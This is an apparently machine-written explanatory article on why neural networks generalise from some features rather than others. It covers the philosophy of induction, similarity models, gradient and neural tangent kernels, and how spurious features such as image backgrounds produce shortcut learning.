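# How Neural Networks Choose Which Features to Generalise From, and How Spurious Features Mislead Them

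## Features, similarity and why every learner must favour some features

Generalisation, in machine learning, is the step from the examples in a model's training data to inputs that the model has never processed. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, and training sets them. The trained network gives an answer for any input, and its answer for a new one depends on which properties of the training examples its parameters came to track. Usually, several properties would have served equally well on those examples. Sometimes the network tracks a spurious feature, which is a property that goes with the right answer in the training data but stops doing so elsewhere. Such a network can perform very well on its training data and still fail in use. The general problem is older than neural networks. Philosophers and psychologists worked out much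 of it between the 1950s and the 1980s, when they asked how anyone gets from observed cases to unobserved ones.

### A classifier that could go by the bird or by the background

Suppose someone wants a program to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. She collects photographs, and an ornithologist marks each one "waterbird" or "landbird". This correct answer is the photograph's label, and a photograph together with its label is a training example. A feature is a property of an input that a model can compute and use to make its prediction, such as the shape of the bill or the amount of blue in the lower half of the picture.

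For each photograph the network puts out a probability for each label. A loss function turns that output and the true label into a number that measures the error. A common choice is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the right label: the loss is 0.11 if p is 0.9, 0.69 if p is 0.5, and 2.30 if p is 0.1. With n examples (x_i, y_i), a network f with parameters θ, and a loss ℓ, the average loss is

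L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i).

Gradient descent lowers L in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is the rate at which L changes as each parameter increases, and then moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the step size. Training a model by minimising L is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It is "empirical" because L is an average over the training examples rather than over all the photographs the program will ever be given.

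Now suppose that the photographer photographed every waterbird in front of water and every landbird in front of trees. (Researchers have built a similar dataset and often use it to test methods for correcting feature use.) A rule that uses the bird and a rule that uses the background both label every training photograph correctly, and if they do so with equal confidence, L has the same value for both. New photographs from the same lakes and woods are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same distribution as the training examples. Both rules do well on those too, so the usual test on held-back photographs cannot distinguish them. A photograph of a duck in a wood is out-of-distribution, since the training data contain nothing like it, and the two rules label it differently.

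### Counting shared features

The program could give the stray duck the label of whichever training photographs it most resembles. The stray duck resembles the ducks on the lake in its body and the sparrows in the wood in its surroundings. To find out which resemblance is greater, one might try counting the features it shares with each group.

The first problem with counting shared features is that any two things share infinitely many. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin illustrated this in 1985 with a plum and a lawnmower. Both weigh less than 10,000 kg, both weigh less than 10,001 kg, neither can hear well, and both can be dropped. They also differ in infinitely many ways.

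Fixing a finite stock of objects and features does not avoid this either, as the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969. His result is called the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. The theorem counts every possible class of n objects as a feature, which an object has if it belongs to the class. Each object can be in or out of a class, so there are 2^n classes. If a class contains two given objects, each of the other n − 2 objects can still be in or out, so 2^(n−2) classes contain both. This number is the same for any two distinct objects, so every pair shares the same number of features.

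We can check this by hand with n = 3. Let the objects be photographs of a duck on a lake, a sparrow in a wood, and the stray duck. There are eight classes: the empty class, three classes of one photograph, three of two, and the class of all three. Any two photographs share exactly two classes, the class of just those two and the class of all three, so the stray duck shares as many classes with the sparrow as with the lake duck. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman went through the same case in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), but left out the empty class, so his total is 2^n − 1. He also noted that each member of a pair has exactly 2^(n−2) features that the other lacks, so counting differences does not distinguish the pairs either.

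A version of the theorem also holds for features that a network can compute from an image, not only for arbitrary classes. We can describe each photograph by whether the bird is a waterbird and whether the background is water. This gives four possible descriptions, from which a computer could derive 2^4 = 16 different yes-or-no features. For any two distinct descriptions, four of these features are true of both, four are true of neither, and eight are true of only one. So any two photographs with different descriptions agree on exactly eight features. The lake duck and the sparrow in the wood differ in both respects, yet they share the feature "the bird matches its background", which the stray duck lacks.

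### What the observed cases leave open

While the theorem concerns resemblance between objects, a separate argument of Goodman's concerns evidence and uses an invented colour word, "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) defines a thing as grue if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations equally support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the two hypotheses differ about any emerald first examined after t, which would be green under the first and blue under the second.

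Goodman argued that "grue" can't be ruled out because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition does so depends on which words are taken as basic. He paired "grue" with "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so for them the definition of "green" would mention a date. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so no test of their form picks out the good predicates. Goodman called a predicate projectible if it can properly carry an induction from observed cases to new ones. He explained projectibility by what he called entrenchment. People have projected "green" in many past hypotheses and "grue" in hardly any, so they keep projecting "green". This is a plausible account of how people choose,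 but it doesn't guarantee that the habit will go on working, and Goodman thought that nobody could guarantee this.

Goodman made the same point without odd words in his essay on similarity. His example is a set of measurements that fall on a straight line when plotted. If the next point is also on the line, it will be like the earlier ones in that respect. But wherever it falls, some curve passes through it and all the earlier points, so it will be like them in lying on that curve. The future, he remarked, "will be in some way like the past", whatever happens. A prediction must specify in which way, and the observed points do not settle that.

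One grue-like rule for the bird photographs uses the bird to classify pictures taken at the lakes and woods the photographer visited, and the background to classify pictures taken anywhere else. This rule fits the training data perfectly.

### Inductive bias

If neither a count of shared features nor the fit to observed cases picks out a rule, the learner needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another that fits the training data equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that learning needs such biases. The sixteen yes-or-no features from before show why when each is treated as a rule for the label "waterbird". The training data contain only waterbirds on water and landbirds among trees, and four of the sixteen rules label both correctly.

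| Rule that fits the training data | Duck in a wood | Sparrow on a lake |
|---|---|---|
| Go by the bird | waterbird | landbird |
| Go by the background | landbird | waterbird |
| "Waterbird" if either the bird or the background belongs to water | waterbird | waterbird |
| "Waterbird" only if both do | landbird | landbird |

On each new kind of photograph, two rules give one answer and two give the other, so a learner that weighted all four equally could not choose an answer. Cullen Schaffer proved a general result of this kind in 1994. Averaged over all possible yes-or-no functions, every learning algorithm does as well on unseen inputs as random guessing. Algorithms succeed in practice because the functions people want them to learn are not an even sample of all possible functions, and the algorithms' biases happen to suit the functions that do come up.

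The preference can take many forms. A nearest-neighbour program is built on the assumption that inputs close together by some measure share a label. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, chooses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two labels. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions of the input, a tendency called simplicity bias, though what counts as simple for a network is not obvious.

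### How well the two premises hold

One objection to the ugly duckling theorem is that it gives the class "the lake duck and the sparrow" the same standing as the class of ducks, when nobody thinks the two are equal. Quine (1969) made roughly this objection in *Natural Kinds*. He held that green emeralds form a kind and grue emeralds do not, and that a projectible predicate is true of all and only the things of a kind. He applied the same idea to a puzzle from Carl Hempel. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf, which is neither black nor a raven, should count as evidence that all ravens are black. On Quine's view it does not, because the non-black things and the non-ravens are not kinds.

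Quine held that the standard of similarity by which creatures sort things into kinds is in some sense innate. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle, without being taught that the ellipse is more similar. He used natural selection to explain why this innate standard fits the world, since creatures whose inductions are usually wrong tend to die before they reproduce.

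This is a good reply to anyone who takes the theorem to show that all things really are equally similar, but the learner must still weight features. An innate standard of similarity is an inductive bias, and Quine explains where animals got theirs and why it often serves them well. A newly initialised network inherits no such standard, so its bias comes from its architecture, starting parameters and training procedure, which engineers chose for other reasons. Quine also thought that people should revise their judgements of similarity as science finds new projectible predicates, such as "positively charged".

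It is also unclear how much calling a kind "natural" explains. Hacking (2007) agrees that some classifications are more natural than others, but denies that there is any definable class of natural kinds and holds that there are only relevant kinds. Goodman would have agreed. He objected to the proposal to count only important features because importance changes with every change of context. For example, which bags at an airport check-in desk are most alike depends on who is comparing them. A bystander may notice their colour and shape, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passenger about where they are going and whose they are.

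For the bird classifier this seems right. A user who wanted to sort the same photographs by habitat would want a program that used the background and would consider the bird a distraction, so neither feature is wrong in itself. Problems arise when the way a learner weights the features doesn't suit the user's purpose, and in ERM only the labels carry information about that purpose.

The second premise, that observed cases leave the choice of features open, still holds for real images however many cases we collect. A single labelled photograph of the stray duck would eliminate the rule that uses the background, which is why varied data help so much. But two rules in the table above would remain, and they disagree about the sparrow on the lake. With only four descriptions, a few more photographs would settle the choice, but real images vary in so many ways that no collection comes near to covering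 the combinations.

Another reply is that scientists routinely choose among theories that fit the data, so there must be a rule for doing it. Scorzato, in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman’s New Riddle of induction*, treats grue as one case of this wider problem and reports that no solution to it is widely accepted, some seventy years on. Simplicity is the usual candidate for the rule, but one can always define a new symbol Ξ that reduces a whole theory, however contrived, to the single equation Ξ = 0. Scorzato proposes comparing the length of theories only in terms of quantities that someone could measure directly. A direct measurement must return a central value and one connected range of error around it, and Ξ generally fails that condition. Whether or not the proposal succeeds, the preference it supplies comes from outside the observations, and Scorzato does not claim that it guarantees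 true predictions. The second premise therefore still holds, and the remaining dispute is over which bias a learner ought to have.

### Two accounts of weighted similarity

Once weights are in the picture, similarity becomes a usable notion again, and psychologists have given it exact forms. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, represents each object as a set of features. If A and B are the feature sets of objects a and b, the similarity of a to b is

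S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

Here A ∩ B is the set of features that the two objects share, A − B the set that only a has, and B − A the set that only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are non-negative weights for the shared and distinctive features. Tversky called this the contrast model. He derived it from assumptions about people's rankings of similarity, one of which is that similarity rises when two objects gain a shared feature or lose a distinctive one. For example, the capital letter E is more like F than like I because E and F share more strokes.

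The stray duck has the features "duck's body" and "trees", the lake duck has "duck's body" and "water", and the sparrow has "sparrow's body" and "trees". If θ = 1, α = β = 0.5 and the saliences of separate features add up, the similarities depend on how salient the bodies and backgrounds are. When a body has salience 3 and a background 1, the similarity of the stray duck to the lake duck is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and its similarity to the sparrow is 1 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −2.

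| Salience of a body | Salience of a background | Stray duck to lake duck | Stray duck to sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |

With equal saliences there is a tie, as in Watanabe's theorem, and the photographs are the same in every row.

Tversky argued against treating dissimilarity as a distance. A distance is the same in both directions, but people judged North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. The contrast model allows for this if the first-named object's distinctive features count for more than the second's, so that α exceeds β. Suppose the shared features have a total salience of 3, North Korea's own features 1 and China's own 4, and set α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. North Korea's similarity to China is then 3 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 1.4, and China's to North Korea is 3 − 3.2 − 0.2 = −0.4. Distances must also obey the triangle inequality,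 and Tversky doubted that dissimilarity does. For example, Jamaica is like Cuba in location and Cuba was like Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia are hardly alike.

The model answers Goodman's complaint about context by letting f vary. Tversky found that a feature shared by everything being compared stops counting, but counts again when something without it joins the set, as when a non-European country joins a list of European ones. But the model needs a list of features to start from, and Tversky explicitly assumed that an earlier process extracts a short list of relevant ones from everything a person knows about an object. *On the similarity of features* objects that people pick out features by judging similarity, so nobody can define the features before the judgement. If that is right, the contrast model describes how people weigh features but doesn't explain where the features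 come from.

Roger Shepard, another psychologist, kept distances in his universal law of generalisation, published in 1987. Each stimulus is a point in a psychological space, and the probability that a learner extends a response from one stimulus to another falls exponentially with the distance d between them, roughly as e^(−kd) for some positive constant k. His example is a bird that has eaten one earthworm and then finds another that looks slightly different. The three photographs could be placed in such a space so that a difference of body adds 3 to the distance and a difference of background adds 1. With k = 1, a response learned on the lake duck would then carry over to the stray duck with a strength of e^(−1), about 0.37, and one learned on the sparrow with a strength of e^(−3), about 0.05. If body added 1 and background added 3, these two strengths would be reversed.

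The evidence for the exponential shape is fairly broad. It came first from people and other animals, and in 2000 Ken Cheng added honeybees. After the bees had learned to find sugar water in a container at one spot, their responses to containers at other spots fell off exponentially with distance from it. Critics pointed to exceptions in experiments by Robert Nosofsky. Shepard replied that those experiments tested how precisely subjects can place a single stimulus, whereas his law concerns how far the region of stimuli with the same consequence extends.

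Shepard's law fixes the shape of the curve but not the scales of the space. Shepard located the stimuli by working backwards from subjects' responses, so the space summarises what a learner already treats as similar. A different measure of distance can also change which stimuli are close together. Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi observed in 2003 that a photograph and its negative are far apart when compared point by point, but very close when distance is measured by the length of the shortest set of instructions for turning one into the other.

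Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths tried to unify Tversky's and Shepard's work in one theory, in which a learner estimates the probability that a new stimulus shares the consequence of an old one. They used a version of Tversky's model that divides the shared features by a weighted total, and set α = 0 and β = 1. Dedre Gentner objected that this reverses Tversky's weights, since in his model the distinctive features of the first-named object count for more. The disagreement is hard to settle with human subjects because nobody can read their weights directly. A neural network is easier to study because researchers can inspect its parameters and calculate how far a training step on one photograph moves the output on another.

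## How a neural network measures similarity between examples

A training step on one photograph also changes the network's output on every other photograph, because all of them pass through the same parameters. Suppose the network gives a single number f_θ(x), positive for "waterbird" and negative for "landbird", and takes one gradient step on a training example x′. The step moves the parameters by −η ℓ′ ∇f_θ(x′), where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on x′, and ∇f_θ(x′) is the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters. A small parameter change δ alters the output on any other input x by about ∇f_θ(x) · δ, so

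change in f(x) ≈ −η ℓ′ ∇f_θ(x) · ∇f_θ(x′).

The step size and the slope do not involve x, so the step's effect on the output on x depends on x only through the inner product K(x, x′) = ∇f_θ(x) · ∇f_θ(x′), which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two inputs as a number, and K is called the gradient kernel. If K is large and positive, a step that raises the output on x′ also raises the output on x. If K is zero, the step does not change the output on x, and if K is negative, the step lowers it.

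Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) arrived at this measure in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* after training a network to align satellite images with maps of buildings. The training examples were badly aligned, with a median error of 18 pixels, but the network's alignments had a median error of only 3.5. The researchers attributed this to the network averaging the noisy labels of similar examples, so they needed a definition of "similar". Dividing K by the lengths of the two gradients gives a version that always lies between −1 and 1. They also showed that, in a network whose connections all have separate parameters, K is a weighted sum over the network's internal activations, in which each term multiplies an activation on x by the same activation on x′. Each term's weight depends on how strongly the output responds to the neurons that use that activation. This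 resembles Tversky's weighted features, but anyone with access to the network's parameters can compute both the features and their weights.

### A worked case with two features

Suppose each photograph is a pair of numbers (4s, c). The background s is +1 for water and −1 for trees, and the bird c is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The background is the spurious feature. The bird is the core feature, whose link to the right answer is meant to hold wherever the model is used. The factor 4 makes the background the larger signal. The model is linear, f(x) = w₁·4s + w₂·c, so its gradient with respect to the weights is the input itself. The similarity between two photographs is therefore the dot product of their inputs, K(x, x′) = 16ss′ + cc′.

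| Photograph | Input | K with the lake duck | K divided by the lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake duck | (4, 1) | 17 | 1 |
| Sparrow on a lake | (4, −1) | 15 | 0.88 |
| Duck in a wood | (−4, 1) | −15 | −0.88 |
| Sparrow in a wood | (−4, −1) | −17 | −1 |

If we train the model from zero weights on the lake duck alone, with target +1 and squared error, every gradient step is a multiple of (4, 1). The weights therefore stay on the line through the origin and (4, 1), and they stop changing when the output reaches 1, at w = (4, 1)/17. The model then outputs (−16 + 1)/17 = −15/17 for the duck in a wood, which has the wrong sign. Adding the sparrow in a wood to the training set with target −1 would not change the final weights, because the model already outputs exactly −1 for it.

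Other weights fit the lake duck just as well. Adding any multiple of (1, −4) to the solution leaves the output on the lake duck unchanged, because 4·1 − 1·4 = 0. Subtracting 4/17 of (1, −4) gives (0, 1), which uses only the bird. Gradient descent never moves in that direction because no training example produces a gradient along it. The model relies on the background here only because of where the weights started and how large the two signals are. If the factor were 1 instead of 4, the output on the stray duck would be 0, and with a factor below 1 it would have the right sign.

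Adding one conflicting photograph to the training data, the duck in a wood with target +1, changes the result. An exact fit must now satisfy 4w₁ + w₂ = 1 and −4w₁ + w₂ = 1, and the only solution is (w₁, w₂) = (0, 1). If training starts from zero on both photographs, the background weight w₁ stays at zero because the two examples push it equally in opposite directions.

That result depends on the model having only two weights. Suppose the photograph of the stray duck has a scratch on it, which the model receives as a third input, set to 4 for this photograph and 0 for all others. Training from zero now ends at weights of (4, 5, 8)/21. The model fits both training photographs exactly, but it gives another duck in a wood, without the scratch, a score of −11/21. It has used the scratch to fit the exception and kept most of its reliance on the background. Large networks have many weights available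 for fitting exceptions this way, so one conflicting example may reduce their reliance on the background much less than it does in the two-weight model.

### The fixed kernel of very wide networks

The kernel of a linear model never changes. In a network with hidden layers, the gradients depend on the current weights, so the kernel K generally changes during training. At finite width, K is also random at initialisation. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) proved that in the limit of infinitely wide layers, K converges to an explicit function and stays constant during training. This limit is called the neural tangent kernel, though researchers also use the name for the gradient kernel of a finite network.

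A network with one hidden layer of n units and a single number as its input shows why. Let

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢx),

where φ is a fixed nonlinear function and the aᵢ and wᵢ start as independent random draws. Its gradient kernel is

K(x, x′) = (1/n) Σ [φ(wᵢx) φ(wᵢx′) + aᵢ² φ′(wᵢx) φ′(wᵢx′) xx′].

The kernel is an average over n units, and an average of many independent draws lies close to its expected value, so the random initial weights barely affect it when n is large. The factor 1/√n also makes the gradient for each parameter small. Together, the parameters can change the output by a fixed amount even if each moves only about 1/√n, and movements that small barely change the kernel. The result depends on this scaling. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), a later survey with the same main title, points out that under the parameterisation engineers normally use, the initial kernel grows without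 bound as the network widens.

When the kernel is fixed, training is equivalent to kernel regression, an older method in which the prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. If the initial output is zero and training runs to an exact fit, then f(x) = Σ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), with the coefficients αᵢ chosen to reproduce the training labels. For the lake duck α is 1/17, so the prediction for the stray duck is −15 × 1/17, as we found earlier. In this limit, we can therefore compute the network's prediction for a new photograph without training it. The same theory shows that training goes fastest along the kernel's largest principal components, and later work uses this to explain why networks favour easily extracted features.

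### How ordinary training changes the kernel

Networks in practical use are often far from this limit. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) contrasts the lazy regime, where internal representations are essentially frozen, with a rich or feature-learning regime, where they adapt and the kernel moves towards the function the network is learning. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains that even an infinitely wide network can learn features under some combinations of parameterisation, starting scale and learning rate.

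A small change to the worked case produces the rich regime. Give each feature two weights in succession instead of one, so that f = u₁v₁·4s + u₂v₂·c, and start all four weights at 0.1. The gradient kernel is now

K(x, x′) = 16(u₁² + v₁²)ss′ + (u₂² + v₂²)cc′.

At the start, the background counts 16 times as much as the bird, as before. But the gradient for u₁ is proportional to v₁, and the gradient for v₁ is proportional to u₁, so a pair of weights grows faster as it gets larger. If we train on the lake duck alone, in very small steps, until the output is 1, the two background weights reach about 0.49 and the two bird weights about 0.15. The background then counts about 176 times as much as the bird, and the network gives the stray duck −0.96, compared with −0.88 from the linear model.

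This is feature learning, and it has made matters worse. The target that the kernel aligns with is the set of training labels, and where the background matches those labels perfectly, the kernel can align with them through the background just as well as through the bird. Researchers usually describe the movement of the kernel as a benefit, since a kernel aligned with the target needs fewer examples. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) found that training with steps so large that it is barely stable strengthens this alignment, and gave a theoretical analysis for two-layer linear networks.

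### Which features get amplified

The gradient of the output with respect to the input, rather than the parameters, shows which features a network has come to depend on. For each training example, multiply this gradient by its own transpose to get a square matrix, and average the matrices. The result is the average gradient outer product:

G = (1/n) Σ ∇ₓf(xᵢ) ∇ₓf(xᵢ)ᵀ.

Each diagonal entry is the average squared sensitivity of the output to one input number. In the linear case, the input gradient is the weight vector, so the diagonal contains the squared weights. These are (16, 1)/289 after training on the lake duck and (0, 1) after adding the stray duck to the training data.

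Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* that networks learn features by encoding this matrix, G, in their weights. If W is a layer's weight matrix, WᵀW records how strongly the layer scales each combination of its inputs. They claimed that after training, WᵀW is proportional to G, taken with respect to that layer's input. Others call this claim the Neural Feature Ansatz. The layer would then amplify features that strongly affect the output, as happened to the background in the example with paired weights.

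Their evidence is mostly correlational. They trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks, and the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. On four tasks with photographs of faces, it was at least 0.97 in the first layer. They proved the relation only for restricted kinds of training, such as training one layer at a time.

In one of the same work's three demonstrations with spurious features, the researchers joined each of 50,000 small pictures of objects to a handwritten digit, and the network relied mainly on the digit. In another, they put a star of 7 × 8 pixels in the corner of 1,000 pictures of trucks and planes, gold for trucks and black for planes. The first-layer weights showed that the network relied only on the star.

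In the third demonstration, the misleading feature occurred naturally in the data. A network trained on 40,000 photographs to detect lipstick reached 90.79% accuracy on test images, but G was large around the eyes. When the researchers replaced the lips in every test image with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.66%. When they replaced the eyes instead, it fell by 27.22%, to slightly above chance. The network was presumably detecting eye make-up or something else that goes with lipstick. This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed the input and measured the effect on accuracy. Its result would hold even if the ansatz were wrong.

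A related experiment shows why such a feature can go unnoticed. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network on images of 500 planes and 53 trucks, again with a star in the corner. The network soon fitted nearly all the training images, but its test accuracy stayed at roughly 80%. As training continued, the network gave more weight to the star's pixels, and test accuracy rose to 99.38% because the test images had the star too. Anyone who looked only at test accuracy would have concluded that the network had become better at recognising planes.

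The ansatz does not always hold exactly. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves that for linear networks with L layers and suitably balanced starting weights, WᵀW in the first layer equals G raised to the power 1/L, so the relation depends on depth. The paper also gives a nonlinear counterexample. The target is [x₁]₊ + [x₂]₊, where [x]₊, known as ReLU, is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with two hidden units can represent this target exactly, with WᵀW equal to the identity matrix. If the inputs fall equally often in all four quadrants, each unit is active half the time and both are active a quarter of the time, so G has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 off it. No positive power of G is proportional to the identity. However, each matrix has equal diagonal entries for the two inputs, and the demonstrations with stars and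 eyes used only diagonals.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, object that the ansatz was an educated guess without a derivation. They derived a different formula for WᵀW, which must hold when training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) has converged, and on two standard image datasets it generally matched the learned weights better. They also constructed training problems in which G is nearly uncorrelated with the weights. G is still useful for choosing features. Radhakrishnan and colleagues built a kernel method that fits the data, rescales the inputs using G and repeats. In Boix-Adsera and colleagues' comparison over 120 tabular datasets, rescaling improved average accuracy slightly, from 83.71% for the same kernel without rescaling to 85.10% for Radhakrishnan and colleagues' method and 85.22% for their own version.

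### The path kernel

The gradient kernel describes one training step, and a finished network is the result of many. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, added them up in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). Let K_t be the gradient kernel at time t, and let ℓ′ₙ(t) be the slope of the loss on training example n at that time. If the steps are infinitely small, the output on any input x at the end of training is

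f_T(x) = f₀(x) − (1/N) Σₙ ∫₀ᵀ K_t(x, xₙ) ℓ′ₙ(t) dt.

Each training example contributes according to how similar it was to x during training and how wrong the network was about it at the time. The path kernel is the integral of K_t over training. In the linear case, K_t stays at −15 for the stray duck and the errors on the lake duck add up to 1/17, so their product is again −15/17.

Domingos concluded that deep networks are approximately kernel machines, which store their training data and compare new inputs with the stored examples. On this view, networks do not discover new representations of the data, although people often credit them with doing so.

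His proof assumed that each training step is infinitely small and uses the whole training set, which isn't how networks are trained in practice. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gave an exact version for classifiers trained with steps of ordinary size. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extended the formula to stochastic training, where each step uses a random batch of examples. The extended formula gives the network's output averaged over the random batches. Its error shrinks in proportion to the learning rate η for plain stochastic gradient descent, and in proportion to √η for the Adam optimiser.

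The optimiser also alters the weighting. Momentum carries part of each step over into the next, so an example's influence decays exponentially over later steps. RMSprop gives less weight to parameters whose gradients have been large. The proofs require smooth networks, so they exclude networks that use ReLU, which is a serious gap because those networks are so common.

Guo and colleagues also showed that, for squared error, the error left after training converges lies almost entirely in the kernel's null space, the parts of the target to which the kernel gives no weight. In a simple analogue, training on the lake duck alone never moved the weights in the direction (1, −4), which would have shifted weight from the background to the bird.

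### Whether networks generalise only by similarity

The path kernel does not settle the matter in favour of similarity, because Domingos's formula differs from an ordinary kernel machine in two ways. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022), a discussion of Domingos's theorem, notes that an ordinary kernel machine starts from a kernel chosen beforehand. The path kernel depends on the weights at every moment of training, so in general nobody can compute it until training is over. The coefficients in Domingos's formula also depend on the input, whereas an ordinary kernel machine uses the same coefficients for every new input.

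A network that classifies by the bird and one that classifies by the background both satisfy the formula. The formula can describe either network's answer for the stray duck after training, but it can't predict that answer in advance. Similarity is predictive only where the kernel hardly changes during training, as in very wide networks of the right kind. Domingos's claim about representations seems weaker than it sounds for a similar reason. The architecture fixes the set of gradient functions that training can select from, but in a large network that set is enormous, and selecting well from it is most of what people mean by learning a representation.

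A more testable version of the claim is that a network can generalise only to inputs that share features with its training data. Mitchell and Bowers (2021) write in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* that both critics and defenders of neural networks have assumed this. They tested the assumption on two tasks devised by the psychologist Gary Marcus and his colleagues.

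The first task is to copy a five-digit binary number. The training data are the 16 even numbers, whose last digit is always 0, and the test data are the 16 odd ones. People copy the odd numbers without difficulty. Mitchell and Bowers compared two networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and no hidden units. One was fully connected, with a separate weight from every input to every output. The other was convolutional, so it applied the same small set of weights at every position. Both learned the training set perfectly. Over 100 runs, the fully connected network copied an average of 12% of the odd numbers correctly, and the convolutional network copied 100%.

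In the second task, a network had to distinguish sequences like "ga ti ga" (ABA) from sequences like "ga ti ti" (ABB), and was then tested on words that weren't in the training data. Each word had its own input units, so the training and test sequences had no active units in common. The fully connected version scored 45%, about the same as guessing. A version that used the same weights for every word scored 100%, although on only four test sequences.

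The gradient kernel K explains both results. Take two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have no active unit in common. With separate weights, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradients equal the inputs and K is 0, so training on one input doesn't change the output for the other. With one shared weight, f = w(x₁ + x₂), both gradients are 1 and so is K. Charpiat and colleagues had shown more generally that any invariance weight sharing builds into a network also appears in its gradient kernel. So the claim is false if similarity means shared input features. If similarity means the network's gradient kernel, these experiments do not contradict the claim, but that kernel can make two inputs similar even when nothing in the inputs would suggest it.

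Mitchell and Bowers identified each task's symmetry and built it into the network by hand, so their experiments show that such generalisation is possible, not that networks find the right symmetry by themselves. Weight sharing also doesn't favour core features over spurious ones. A convolutional network that has learned to respond to a duck, or to a patch of water, in one corner of a photograph will tend to respond to it in another corner.

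## What makes a shared feature spurious

The gradient kernel measures how much a shared background adds to the similarity of two photographs, but it doesn't determine whether the background should count. Researchers decide that in different ways. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or from a third variable that affects both. Few machine learning researchers use the word this way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, classified 287 papers on the subject and found only 12 that took a causal view. More common reasons for calling a correlation spurious were that it doesn't generalise (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80), or is one a person would not use (53). Some papers gave several reasons.

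### Four definitions

Under the causal definition, a feature is spurious if it does not cause the label. This can be tested by changing only the feature and seeing whether the label changes. Bell and Wang's example of the tides shows why this definition may be too strict. The tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so their correlation is spurious, but it is stable, so someone could predict the tides from the moonlight fairly well.

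The stability definition avoids this problem. Under this definition, a feature is spurious if its link to the label changes between environments, meaning sources or conditions of data collection, such as different hospitals. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains the word "spurious" this way. But no correlation holds under every possible distribution, so every feature would be spurious without a limit on which environments count. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify this limit.

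A third approach starts from what the designer wanted. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures of this kind, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their location. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels all fit the training data, and Geirhos and colleagues write that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". They call a rule a shortcut if it works on in-distribution data but fails on out-of-distribution tests where the intended rule succeeds.

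The counterfactual definition comes from Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let Z be information that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the input that would have occurred if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′,

except in cases with probability zero. For example, a program that predicts a film review's star rating should not change its answer when someone replaces "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant". This is a condition on the predictor, and it says nothing about which features belong in Z. Veitch and colleagues leave that to the analyst's judgement.

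Under a workable definition, a feature is spurious if its link to the label can fail in the settings where people will use the model. This depends on the designer's intent as well as the link's stability, because the designer has to say what those settings are.

### Shortcuts, confounders, artefacts and simple features

A spurious feature is present in the data whether or not a model uses it, and a model that relies on it has learned a shortcut. For example, the backgrounds in a set of photographs can predict the labels, but a network that ignores the backgrounds has not learned that shortcut.

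In causal analysis, a confounder is a common cause of two variables. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) applies this definition to the waterbirds. A bird's body and abilities determine both where it lives and whether it is a waterbird, so they are the confounder and the background is one of their effects. Many researchers use the word more loosely. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), for instance, uses "confounder" for the misleading feature itself, such as a watermark.

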